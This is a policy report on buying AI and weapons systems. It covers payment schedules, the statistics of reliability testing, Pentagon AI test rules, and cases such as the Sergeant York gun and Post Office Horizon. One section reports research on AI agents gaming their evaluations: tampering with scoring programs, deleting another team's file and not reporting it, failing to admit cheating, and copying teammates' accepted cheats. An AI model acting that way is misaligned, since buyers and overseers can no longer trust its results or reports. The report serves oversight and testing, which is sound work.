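Both vendors would bid under Schedule A, but only the better one would bid under Schedule B. Schedule B screens out the weaker vendor only if vendors judge their chances realistically. The better vendor might also want a higher price, because financing would take about two thirds of its profit. If it added the full $825,000 to the final payment, the office would pay about 8% more for a tool that worked but lose $6 million less on one that failed the trial. Schedule B would then be cheaper on average if the chance of failure was above about 12%.

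The office could help a small firm by moving $2 million from the final payment to the test on unseen data. The firm would then have $4.5 million before the field trial, but would still have to show a result to get most of it. Paying promptly would help too. NASA paid its cargo partners within three days of approving a milestone, whereas payment under a normal contract could take up to 30 days. A company the size of Google or Microsoft needs neither concession, so an agency buying from one has little reason to accept a schedule like A.

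## How much testing would show that an AI system is reliable?

Making payment depend on a field trial protects the buyer only if the trial can distinguish a good system from a poor one. A system that gets one case in ten wrong still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, so a short, flawless demonstration is very weak evidence of reliability.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a system handles each case correctly with probability R, its reliability. Suppose also that the cases are independent, so that the result on one gives no clue to the result on another. The chance that the system gets n cases in a row right is then Rⁿ. If it gets them all right when that chance was 5% or less, the buyer can say with 95% confidence that its reliability is at least R. For any confidence level C, a test without failures must be long enough that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C, which means:

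n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9) is 28.4, so the buyer needs 29 trials.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one failure is allowed | Errors a year in a million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,000 |

A benefits office that used a 99% reliable system to process a million claims a year would get about 40 wrong every working day. If a system makes no errors in a test, its highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the error rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

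A strict test also rejects some good systems. If the test allows no errors in 299 trials, a system that is 99.9% reliable has a 26% chance of failing. If the buyer instead runs 473 trials and allows one error, that chance falls to 8%, while a system that is only 99% reliable is still just as likely to fail.

Allowing retakes makes it more likely that an inadequate system will pass by luck. A system that is exactly 99% reliable has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, which allows no failures. If the vendor submits ten new versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts or count the failures from all of them.

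The number of relevant trials can also be much smaller than the size of the test. In the Army's hypothetical launcher test, only 100 of the 10,000 images showed a launcher. If a program found 90 of those, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least about 84% of launchers.

### Why AI breaks the assumptions

Test cases often resemble one another. Suppose a model that assesses storm damage from images gets 299 buildings right, 23 from each of 13 storms. Images from the same storm share a camera, lighting and a local style of construction, so a model that gets one building right will probably get the others right too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the cases within a group are. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 5.4 and the 299 buildings count as about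 55 independent ones, so the test shows a reliability of about 95% rather than 99%.

The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test. FEMA's damage-assessment model confused types of dwelling and was likely to have trouble in unfamiliar regions, and a good overall score could have hidden both weaknesses. Images from Florida, however many, would not show how well the model works in Alaska. If 5% of the buildings in a random sample of 299 are mobile homes, the sample contains about 15 of them. Even if the model gets every building right, those 15 show only that it is at least 82% reliable on mobile homes. To show 99% reliability on mobile homes, FEMA would need to test 299 of them. To show it for five types of dwelling in each of six regions, FEMA would need 8,970 buildings.

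According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security acquired this kind of capability to quickly identify which areas needed more attention after a disaster. If the errors were concentrated in one type of home, people living in those homes might have waited longer for help.

The error rate also depends on how carefully people check the system's answers. Suppose a claims tool is right 95% of the time and a clerk checks every answer. If the clerk catches 80% of the tool's errors, 1% of claims end up wrong. After months of mostly correct answers, the clerk may check less carefully and catch only 30%, which leaves 3.5% of claims wrong. In a million claims, that is 35,000 errors instead of 10,000, although the tool has not changed. A one-week trial with attentive clerks would not reveal this increase.

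Some test questions may have been in the model's training data. If 30% of them were, along with their answers, and the model gets all of those right but only 85% of the others, it will score 89.5%. The buyer may not be able to detect this, because vendors rarely publish all their training data.

Finally, an update to the system can make earlier test results obsolete. If checking a case costs $10, a test with 2,995 new cases costs about $30,000, and repeating it for a new version every month costs about $360,000 a year. Reusing old cases would save money, but each reuse gives the vendor another chance to learn them or adjust the model to them.

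### How the Pentagon's manual deals with these problems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing of AI. Its main safeguard is to separate the data into four sets:

- **Training data.** Developers use these to build the model, and testers may not use them to judge how it performs in operations.
- **Validation data.** These come from the same population, and developers use them to adjust the model's settings.
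- **Test data.** Developers and testers share these and use them to check the finished model.
- **Independent test data.** Developers never see these. They contain none of the items in the other sets, and they should include faulty inputs and cases unlike the training data.

Testers should measure how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the conditions of use. Testers also hold back the independent test set, and the programme has to appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data. These rules work well against leaked questions and make it harder for a vendor to pass on easy cases alone.

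Testers also have to study the people who use the system. They assess whether users can predict what it will do, understand its decisions, and notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A survey is a poor measure of misplaced trust, though, because people who trust a system too much don't know it. Testers could measure misplaced trust more directly by planting known errors and counting how many the operators catch.

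The manual also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger another test once the system is in service. Testers must help to detect drift quickly and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For a rented model, returning to an earlier version may be possible only if the vendor keeps that version running, so the buyer needs to require this in the contract. Testers are also supposed to get access to the model's training data and technical details, which companies that sell general-purpose models may refuse to provide.

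The manual sets no minimum number of trials and leaves the scope of testing to an assessment of the risks. Courtney reports that the services have separate standards for sample sizes and statistical methods, even for systems with comparable risks. Some flexibility makes sense, since a targeting system needs more evidence than a maintenance tool, but it also lets an office in a hurry settle for a small test.

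### Getting more from fewer tests

The Pentagon's test office says that live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible". Even three regions, three kinds of weather, three types of target and three cameras produce 81 combinations. Testers can choose nine of the 81 so that every pair of conditions, such as snow with a particular camera, occurs at least once. This is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the manual. It is good at revealing faults that arise when two conditions coincide, but nine tests are far too few to estimate an error rate.

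Testers can also look for faults without knowing the right answers. In differential testing, they give the same inputs to similar systems and investigate any cases where the outputs differ. If two damage models disagreed about 200 of 10,000 houses, inspectors could start with those 200. If they checked only those houses, they would miss the errors that both models shared, and shared errors could be common if both models learned from similar images.

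Simulation lets testers try dangerous or rare situations, but DOT&E stresses that they must keep checking the simulation against physical tests. The office also wants to reduce or even remove the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combining their results would save time and give testers more data. But counting a vendor's results on familiar cases as if they were independent field trials would be risky, because many easy successes could outweigh a few revealing failures.

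### Do the Pentagon's rules still apply?

The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, updated through July 2026, still lists the 2024 manual without amendments. But the procedures may soon change, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its testing policy and manuals. The Barrier Removal Board can already waive some of the current procedures.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. It therefore suits software like Maven's, but not the chatbots and agents that the department has since put on its classified networks. The department planned to extend the manual once suitable test procedures had matured. Courtney notes that Congress has also asked for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models.

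The Department of Defense's manuals set out what it requires, and its guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed it in 2026. The department finished a companion guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025).

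The Department of Defense's guidebook, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the testing methods and tools as still emerging and says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations. It recommends revising the measures as testers learn more, which is sensible only before the final test.

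### GSA's repeated tests

GSA buys general chat models for USAi, so it can't test every task that every agency might give them. Its staff told GAO that they repeat a general set of tests over time and also run a suite of reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts. GSA therefore has at least some evidence before it makes the larger commitment.

Two versions of a model are easier to compare when they answer the same questions. Suppose an old and a new version both answer a set of 1,000 questions, and the new one corrects 40 of the old one's errors but gets 25 wrong that the old one got right. Its score rises by 1.5 percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 12, so the gain is weak grounds for paying a much higher price.

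The 25 new errors may matter more than the average score. If most of them concern tax rules, a tax office should probably keep the old version even though the new one scores better overall. GSA's results would be more useful to such an office if they were published by type of task. Agencies would still need their own tests for important uses, and GSA officials told GAO that high-impact uses require additional testing and continuing monitoring.

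### How widely current models differ

Some AI systems pass tests by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI agent on a long task may tamper with the program that scores it or find a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

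The table combines scores from Gray Swan's website with scores from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
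| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Rates for Google's models alone range from 8% to almost 63%, so an agency can't judge a model by the company that makes it. All four companies have sold AI to federal agencies for a dollar or less, so agencies couldn't judge the models by price either.

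Small differences in the table mean little because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. The test is closer to 25 independent trials than to the total number of runs. It can clearly distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but probably not from GPT-6.2 Sol.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This helps buyers, but they cannot easily check whether the scenarios resemble their own work. An agent that never cheats may also misread a form or give wrong advice, so the rate of cheating does not measure how often an agent makes errors.

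Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for at least one of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are higher than those in the table, which covers different models, so the difference may reflect the models, the tasks or both.

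An agency cannot rely on an AI agent to report its own cheating. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable at spotting cheats. Efroni's solution is to build known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. An agency could do the same in its acceptance tests, though it would learn only about the loopholes it had planted.

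A model's record when it works alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agency that plans to use agents in teams should therefore test them in teams.

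Vaid also found that when agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate cheat. Many acceptance tests use a similar rule. A buyer can reduce the risk of cheating by hiding some of the checks and having people examine a sample of the work.

### Letting use grow with the evidence

As some officials say, no amount of testing can fully prove that an AI system is reliable. A buyer would need about 3 million error-free trials just to show that the error rate is below one in a million.

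Most agencies need only enough evidence to know that the harm from errors is tolerable, and collecting it is often practical. If a clerk can check a form in five minutes, checking 299 forms takes about 25 hours. Agencies should run a test of that size before placing a multimillion-dollar order, even though no test can make them certain that the system is reliable.

In staged deployment, the agency starts the system on a small amount of low-risk work and gives it more as evidence of its reliability builds up. Suppose the claims office handles a million claims a year, or about 83,000 a month, and will tolerate at most 100 serious errors a month from its tool. It can set the tool's monthly workload by dividing 100 by the highest serious-error rate that is plausible given the evidence.

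| Checked claims with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Claims the tool may handle alone each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | None; clerks decide every claim while the tool runs alongside |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 33,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | All 83,000 |

One serious error need not end the rollout. If the office found one serious error in 2,995 claims, the highest plausible error rate would be about 0.16%, and the tool could handle about 63,000 claims a month. Several errors would lower that monthly limit much further. The office should check a random sample of the claims the tool is about to take on, and the clerks doing the checks should not see the tool's answers first. Because the office looks at the results repeatedly, it should treat these limits as slightly optimistic.

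This approach fits an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. Courtney describes it as the best standard for approving military AI and proposes a certification pathway with several tiers. Evidence that a tool reads typed claims well would justify using it for those, but the clerks would keep processing handwritten claims until the office had tested the tool on them.

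Staging has its own problems. The office has to be able to find and correct any wrong payments from the early stages. Where an error could kill someone, a limit of 100 a month is not enough protection, so the early stages have to take place in simulation or on a test range. Officials may also move to the next stage because it is scheduled, before they have the evidence to justify it.

After a major update, the office would have to return to an earlier stage, at least until it had repeated the main tests. It can do that only if it still has enough trained clerks to take back the work, so it should count their pay as part of the tool's cost.

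## What happened when weapons were bought before field testing was finished?

In the 1980s, the US Army ordered 146 Sergeant York anti-aircraft guns before anyone had tested the gun in realistic battlefield conditions. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, when the Army had received 64.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a pair of 40-mm cannon on an old tank chassis, aimed by radar and a computer. The Army intended it to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and to have the first in service within six and a half years. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), seven other major Army weapons had taken 12 years on average.

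To save time, the Army told companies to use parts that already worked in other weapons, kept its supervision to a minimum and planned to start production before development was finished. Producing a system while still developing and testing it is called concurrency.

Ford Aerospace won the contract in May 1981. The contract gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at prices set while Ford still had a competitor. Each option came due on a fixed date, whether or not the gun had met any standard by then. When the first came due in May 1982, Pentagon officials approved an order for 50 guns, although a test the previous winter had not shown that Ford had corrected all the prototype's faults.

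The Army's test agencies then tried to begin a seven-month reliability test. After three failed attempts to get the prototype ready, they declared it unsuitable for testing. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) urged the Pentagon to get an assessment of the gun's reliability before the second option. The Army ordered another 96 guns that year. The Pentagon responded to such warnings by saying that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule saved money.

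The decisive tests came in 1985, in the fourth year of production.

| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract specifications met | 163 | 141 |
| Average time between failures, turret power system | 260 hours | 36 hours |
| Average time between failures, whole gun | 37 hours | 21 hours |
| Share of time ready for operations | 90% | 64% at best, or about 33% counting waits for parts and paperwork |
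| Average repair time | 1 hour at most | 2 hours |

If failures occur at random, a gun that averages 37 hours between failures has a 52% chance of running for a full day without one. If the average is 21 hours, the chance is 32%.

The gun met 86% of its specifications but did badly in simulated combat, where helicopters stayed beyond its range and fired on the troops it was supposed to protect. The contract's warranty was unusually broad for its time, but it did not cover this. It required Ford to correct any failure to meet the specifications at no extra charge, and the Army measured those in a controlled developmental test. Congress made a similar mistake. According to Time, it agreed to release more money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met its contract specifications, but a gun could have met all of them and still failed to protect troops in combat.

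The Army had decided in advance that, to pass the operational test, the new gun had to keep friendly losses 27% to 36% lower than with the Vulcan, the gun already in service. The test produced 51 valid trials, but officials disagreed about how to assess them. One Army centre gave more weight to about 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft, and judged the new gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency left out trials in which the aircraft had posed no threat, and judged that the gun met the criterion. The Army officially concluded that the new gun was significantly better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon's new operational test office, DOT&E, reviewed the same data and found that the gun did not adequately protect friendly forces.

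The Pentagon told GAO that the Army's later assessments used more complete results than the first. That may be true, but setting a criterion in advance offers little protection if officials can decide afterwards which trials count.

Weinberger sided with DOT&E. He said the tests had shown only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985).

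### Who hid the gun's faults?

According to a case study by an Army lawyer, published by the Department of the Army (1988), the Pentagon's inspector general investigated complaints about the May 1982 decision on the gun. He found that the operational test data officials needed did not exist yet, and that the Army had instead presented developmental results in a way that made them look operational. He also thought the Army had overstated how well the gun engaged and killed targets. The complete data arrived in November, six months after the decision.

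The Army's reports to Congress also made test results look better than they were. Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, testified about a durability test in which the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and drove fewer than 300 miles because parts kept failing. The data sheet for Congress said only that the Army had done less testing than planned. The Army's sheets also omitted some safety faults.

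None of these accounts reports that Ford hid a technical fault from the Army, but the inspector general said that Ford got subcontracts for $84 million less than the prices it gave the government. The Army disputed this. Ford also hired the former director of the tests at Fort Bliss shortly after it won the production contract. An official who hopes for a job with a vendor has a motive to go easy on it, though nobody showed that the director had done so.

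The order may not have been worth much to Ford. Sources close to the company said it expected to lose more than $200 million on the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989), although another source called that figure greatly exaggerated. A retired general who had commanded the Army's air defence centre thought the third option would have been very expensive for Ford, because the company would have had to fix the faults. In the simple disclosure model, a vendor has no reason to hide faults to keep an order that loses money. Ford could still have hoped to recover its losses on later guns, whose price it had not yet agreed with the Army.

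The early commitment had a clearer effect on the buyer. GAO concluded that officials gave too much weight to the favourable option prices, even when serious faults were known. Few people were allowed to follow the project closely, so nobody outside it was well placed to object. The faults arose because combining the parts proved harder than anyone had expected, not because of the commitment. But the commitment left little time to fix them before the Army placed its orders.

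The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System in much the same way and had it in service in just over six years, only four months late. The rocket system was simpler and did not have to track moving targets. The Army also scheduled an operational test of production units before approving full production. So concurrency can work when the technology is undemanding and a realistic test comes before the largest order.

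The Sergeant York cost taxpayers $1.445 billion, and the Army never used the gun. Ordering in yearly batches kept the Army from buying all 614.

### The stories about the gun

The best-known story is that the gun mistook a fan in a latrine for a helicopter. *Shooting Down a Loser*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from the day after the cancellation, says the gun's sensors aimed at the fan, "presumably blowing it to bits". The Army lawyer says the radar locked on to the fan but does not mention any shots. He dates the incident to November 1982 and says the first guns had already left the production line, but GAO dates the first delivery to March 1984. Something like this probably happened, but the date looks wrong, and the claim that the gun destroyed the fan was a guess.

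Another story is that the Army faked hits by blowing up target drones from the ground. But according to an eyewitness quoted in the Department of the Army case study, the range safety officer destroyed the drones after the gun had hit them and knocked them out of control. There is better evidence for two less famous stories. At a demonstration in February 1982, the gun reportedly swung towards the reviewing stand, and a Ford manager blamed electronics that were damp from a wash. In the July 1984 test, the radar could not find a stationary drone until technicians had fitted the drone with four reflectors.

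### What DOT&E can and cannot stop

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in September 1983. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), it acted after reports that officials had a conflict of interest because they oversaw operational tests of the weapons they developed and bought. Tests were inadequate, and troops received weapons that worked badly. Later accounts often name the Sergeant York as one of the scandals behind the law. Its early troubles may well have influenced Congress, but its worst results came in 1985, after the office was created.

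The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress and is independent of the people who develop and buy the weapons. The office approves the plans for operational tests, can send observers, and publishes its own assessment of the results. Under the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational test.

The law does not require the weapon to pass field testing. GAO names three systems that the Pentagon put into full production despite unfavourable DOT&E reports: the M1A2 tank, the C-17 transport aircraft and Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that had met only 18 of its 71 performance criteria.

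The office has more influence over what gets tested. For the Javelin anti-tank missile, it insisted that soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army replaced. On the M1A2, the turret moved without a command and the machine gun fired by accident. The Army thought more operational testing was unnecessary, but DOT&E obtained it. The tests showed that the Army's first repairs had not worked, but a second round of repairs did.

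The military services often complained that such tests were unnecessary or too expensive. In the 13 programmes GAO studied, the services consistently wanted less testing and accepted more risk. But nearly all of their own test commanders wanted an independent office, partly because its support made it easier to say unpopular things.

### The F-35

The rule on low-rate production can do little to restrain a determined buyer, as the F-35 fighter shows. The Pentagon began ordering production aircraft in 2007, soon after the first test flight. It did not complete the initial operational test until September 2023, and it approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had built roughly 1,000 aircraft that were officially classed as low-rate production.

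*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, says that low-rate production is often limited to about 10% of the total purchase. Low-rate production of the F-35 went far beyond that. The government caused part of the delay in testing, because the last trials needed a simulator that the Navy finished years late.

Buying aircraft before testing is finished is expensive when a test reveals a fault in those already built. In 2010, for example, a fatigue test on the F-35B, the version that can land vertically, produced a crack in a main bulkhead after about 1,500 hours. Engineers had to change the design and strengthen the aircraft already built. In 2012, Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice". GAO reported in 2013 that the F-35 programme expected to spend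 about $1.7 billion on rework for its first ten production lots.

The refits cost little compared with the whole programme, then expected to cost nearly $400 billion, and stopping the production line would also have cost money. The Pentagon's loss of freedom to choose was probably more serious. With hundreds of aircraft delivered, allies waiting for theirs and older fighters wearing out, no test result was likely to lead to cancellation.

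DOT&E and GAO described the main faults in public year after year, and Congress kept funding the aircraft, so there is little sign that anyone needed to hide them. The government also paid most of the cost of changes to the earliest aircraft, which gave Lockheed Martin less financial reason to conceal faults. Early commitment caused the refits, because the Pentagon was buying aircraft while test results were still changing the design.

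### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. The office was back up to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cuts reduced land warfare posts from 19 to five, while the cyber programme kept nine of its ten. The office also lost a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Military Times (2026).

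According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He also said the changes would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he described the general aim as "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," but a weapon that fails in combat also increases operational risk.

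The savings are hard to assess because the Pentagon has not published the calculation. At $300 million a year, the cuts would take almost five years to save what the Sergeant York cost in 1980s dollars. They could therefore lose money if they allowed even one comparable failure in that time. This assumes that a full-strength office would have stopped the failure, which the F-35 gives some reason to doubt.

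The number of programmes that DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. (Breaking Defense describes 90 programmes as removed from a list of 173, but in GAO's table 173 is the number that remained.) Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Operational testing of the XM7, the Army's new rifle, was one of the losses. POGO notes that the office itself had found that the rifle, with its electronic sight, was unlikely to get through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

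The office covers even fewer of the fastest programmes, which use the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for quick prototypes and rapid fielding that skips many of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. The law does not explicitly require it to oversee any of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests.

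The remaining staff also said they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know well. For about two months they had trouble accessing test data, which a contractor had managed. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any such weapon, though one would be harder to find with fewer testers.

Outsiders now have less information too, because by 31 July 2026 the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them. Terrill (2026) reported the dispute in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. By law the director must still send Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version if the main one is restricted. The two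 legislators say that Congress always meant the public to see it. Without public reports, a company considering a rival's component, or an ally considering the same weapon, has to rely more on the vendor's claims.

### Recent trials of autonomous weapons

The newest systems depend on software, which is much easier to change after delivery than a structural part such as a bulkhead. The evidence on these systems so far comes mostly from leaked documents and press reports about trials, so there is less of it than there is on the Sergeant York.

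In July 2025, the Army awarded a contract of about $100 million for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network that shares data and orders on the battlefield. The contract went to a team led by Anduril, the company that took over the Army's headset programme. In September, the Army's chief technology officer for the project wrote in an internal memo that the prototype was "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what, track what users did or confirm that the software was secure. When the memo became public in October, Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and the Army said it had already dealt with the main problems.

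The Army's own staff found and documented these faults within months of the award, so neither the vendor nor the project office had kept them from the buyer. Because the contract was for a prototype, the early commitment would have done harm only if the Army had given the network to more units before fixing it.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that one of the Navy's drone boats had stalled during a test off California and another had hit it and run over its deck. In an earlier accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the problems to software failures and human error. The Navy had by then committed at least $160 million to one of the boat makers, which was building dozens of boats a month. Buying many boats before the steering software works is another case of concurrency, though the finished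 boats may need only a software update.

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures involving Anduril. More than a dozen drone boats that used its software had stopped in the water during a Navy exercise that May, and sailors had warned in writing that lives could be at risk. A test of its drone interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukrainian troops had stopped using its Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets.

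Anduril replied that it tests constantly, expects to fail often and improves its products as a result. This is a fair defence of the boats and the interceptor. A company whose tests never fail is probably making them too easy, and Anduril could hardly have hidden the boats' failure, since Navy personnel saw it. The defence is weaker for the Altius, because troops discovered its faults while fighting a war.

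Whether failed tests lead to better weapons also depends on when the buyer places its orders. The Army had a "test-fix-test" plan for the Sergeant York too, but it ordered the second batch of guns before Ford had fixed the faults found in the first round of tests.

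## What did vendors of government software and AI disclose about known faults?

In most of the weapons programmes, military testers or troops saw the faults for themselves. Civilian agencies often have no testers of their own, so they depend more on what the vendor tells them. Three cases show what can happen as a result: Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office; Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system; and Evolv Express, an AI weapons scanner used in American schools. Horizon and Phoenix are ordinary software, not AI, but official investigators have examined both in unusual depth.

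| | Horizon | Phoenix | Evolv Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the buyer commit? | It accepted the system in 1999 with faults outstanding | It hired IBM in 2011 and cut its payroll staff before the software was ready | Schools signed contracts lasting several years |
| What did the vendor know? | Some of its staff knew before the rollout that the figures could be false | It knew the budget was far too small; the auditors did not examine its records | A private test had missed 42% of large knives |
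| What did the buyer hear? | Some of its own staff knew of faults | The project's managers knew of serious faults, but told their superior that all was ready | Allegedly, a report stripped of some bad results |
| How did the fault come out? | Branch managers went to court | Employees received the wrong pay | A pupil was stabbed, and a university released a report by mistake |

### Post Office Horizon

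Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and worked out how much cash the branch should have. Subpostmasters, who are self-employed, ran most of the branches and had to make up shortfalls themselves. A software fault that created a false shortfall could therefore look like carelessness or theft.

The Post Office committed to Horizon well before it knew whether the system was reliable. It ordered the system in 1996 with the government's Benefits Agency, which pulled out in 1999. That summer, the Post Office and the supplier, a Fujitsu group company called ICL Pathway, disagreed about how serious several faults were, including discrepancies in branch accounts. The Post Office accepted the system in September, on terms that left ICL Pathway to fix some of the faults later.

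The rollout began at about the same time and was complete by early 2002, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The inquiry also found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false figures. The Post Office knew about some accounting problems too, since it had argued about them that summer. It is less clear whether Fujitsu's staff knew of worse problems and didn't disclose them.

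In 2010, Fujitsu supplied a new version, Horizon Online. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, writes in its *Introduction* that this version also showed illusory gains and losses, and that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew it.

From about 2000 to 2013, the Post Office pursued branch managers for losses that the Horizon software had created, and courts convicted about 1,000 of them, according to Southern Riverina News. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that 50 to 60 of the people prosecuted were not convicted. Williams concluded that Post Office executives knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, yet maintained the fiction that it was accurate. City AM's headline also attributes the fiction to Fujitsu's managers, but Williams's finding is about the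 Post Office.

BTW Media points out that Fujitsu did not bring the prosecutions but controlled much of the technical evidence behind them. If Fujitsu had told a court that Horizon could report losses that had not occurred, it would have damaged the cases of its customer, the Post Office, as well as its own reputation. The disclosure model depends on the buyer wanting to hear about faults. By this stage, the Post Office had its own reasons not to want them disclosed, and the people who most needed the information were not parties to the contract.

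The faults in Horizon came out mainly because a group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The High Court's 2019 judgment and a later Court of Appeal ruling made the system's reliability the central issue in the scandal. After a television drama in 2024 caused public outrage, Parliament passed legislation to clear those convicted.

The inquiry has not yet made final findings on how much Fujitsu, the supplier, was to blame. Its first volume covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. In July 2026, Williams said that he was still completing the other five volumes and that they should appear together. People he criticises get a chance to respond before publication.

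Fujitsu's bill has not been settled either. In July 2025, the company apologised again and said it was discussing a contribution to compensation with the government, but it gave no figure (Fujitsu, 2025). By June 2026, victims had received about £1.6 billion. That month, a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Fujitsu also faces a police investigation and a lawsuit from a former subpostmaster, and it has been losing government business (Computer Weekly, *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*).

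A penalty this late is a weak deterrent. At an interest rate of 5%, a company can cover a fine of £100 million due in 25 years by setting aside about £30 million now. Most of the managers who made the decisions will probably have left by then.

The version of Horizon now in use dates from 2017. Williams began the inquiry assuming it was much more robust than its predecessors, but he has since indicated that he may have to revise that view.

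### Phoenix

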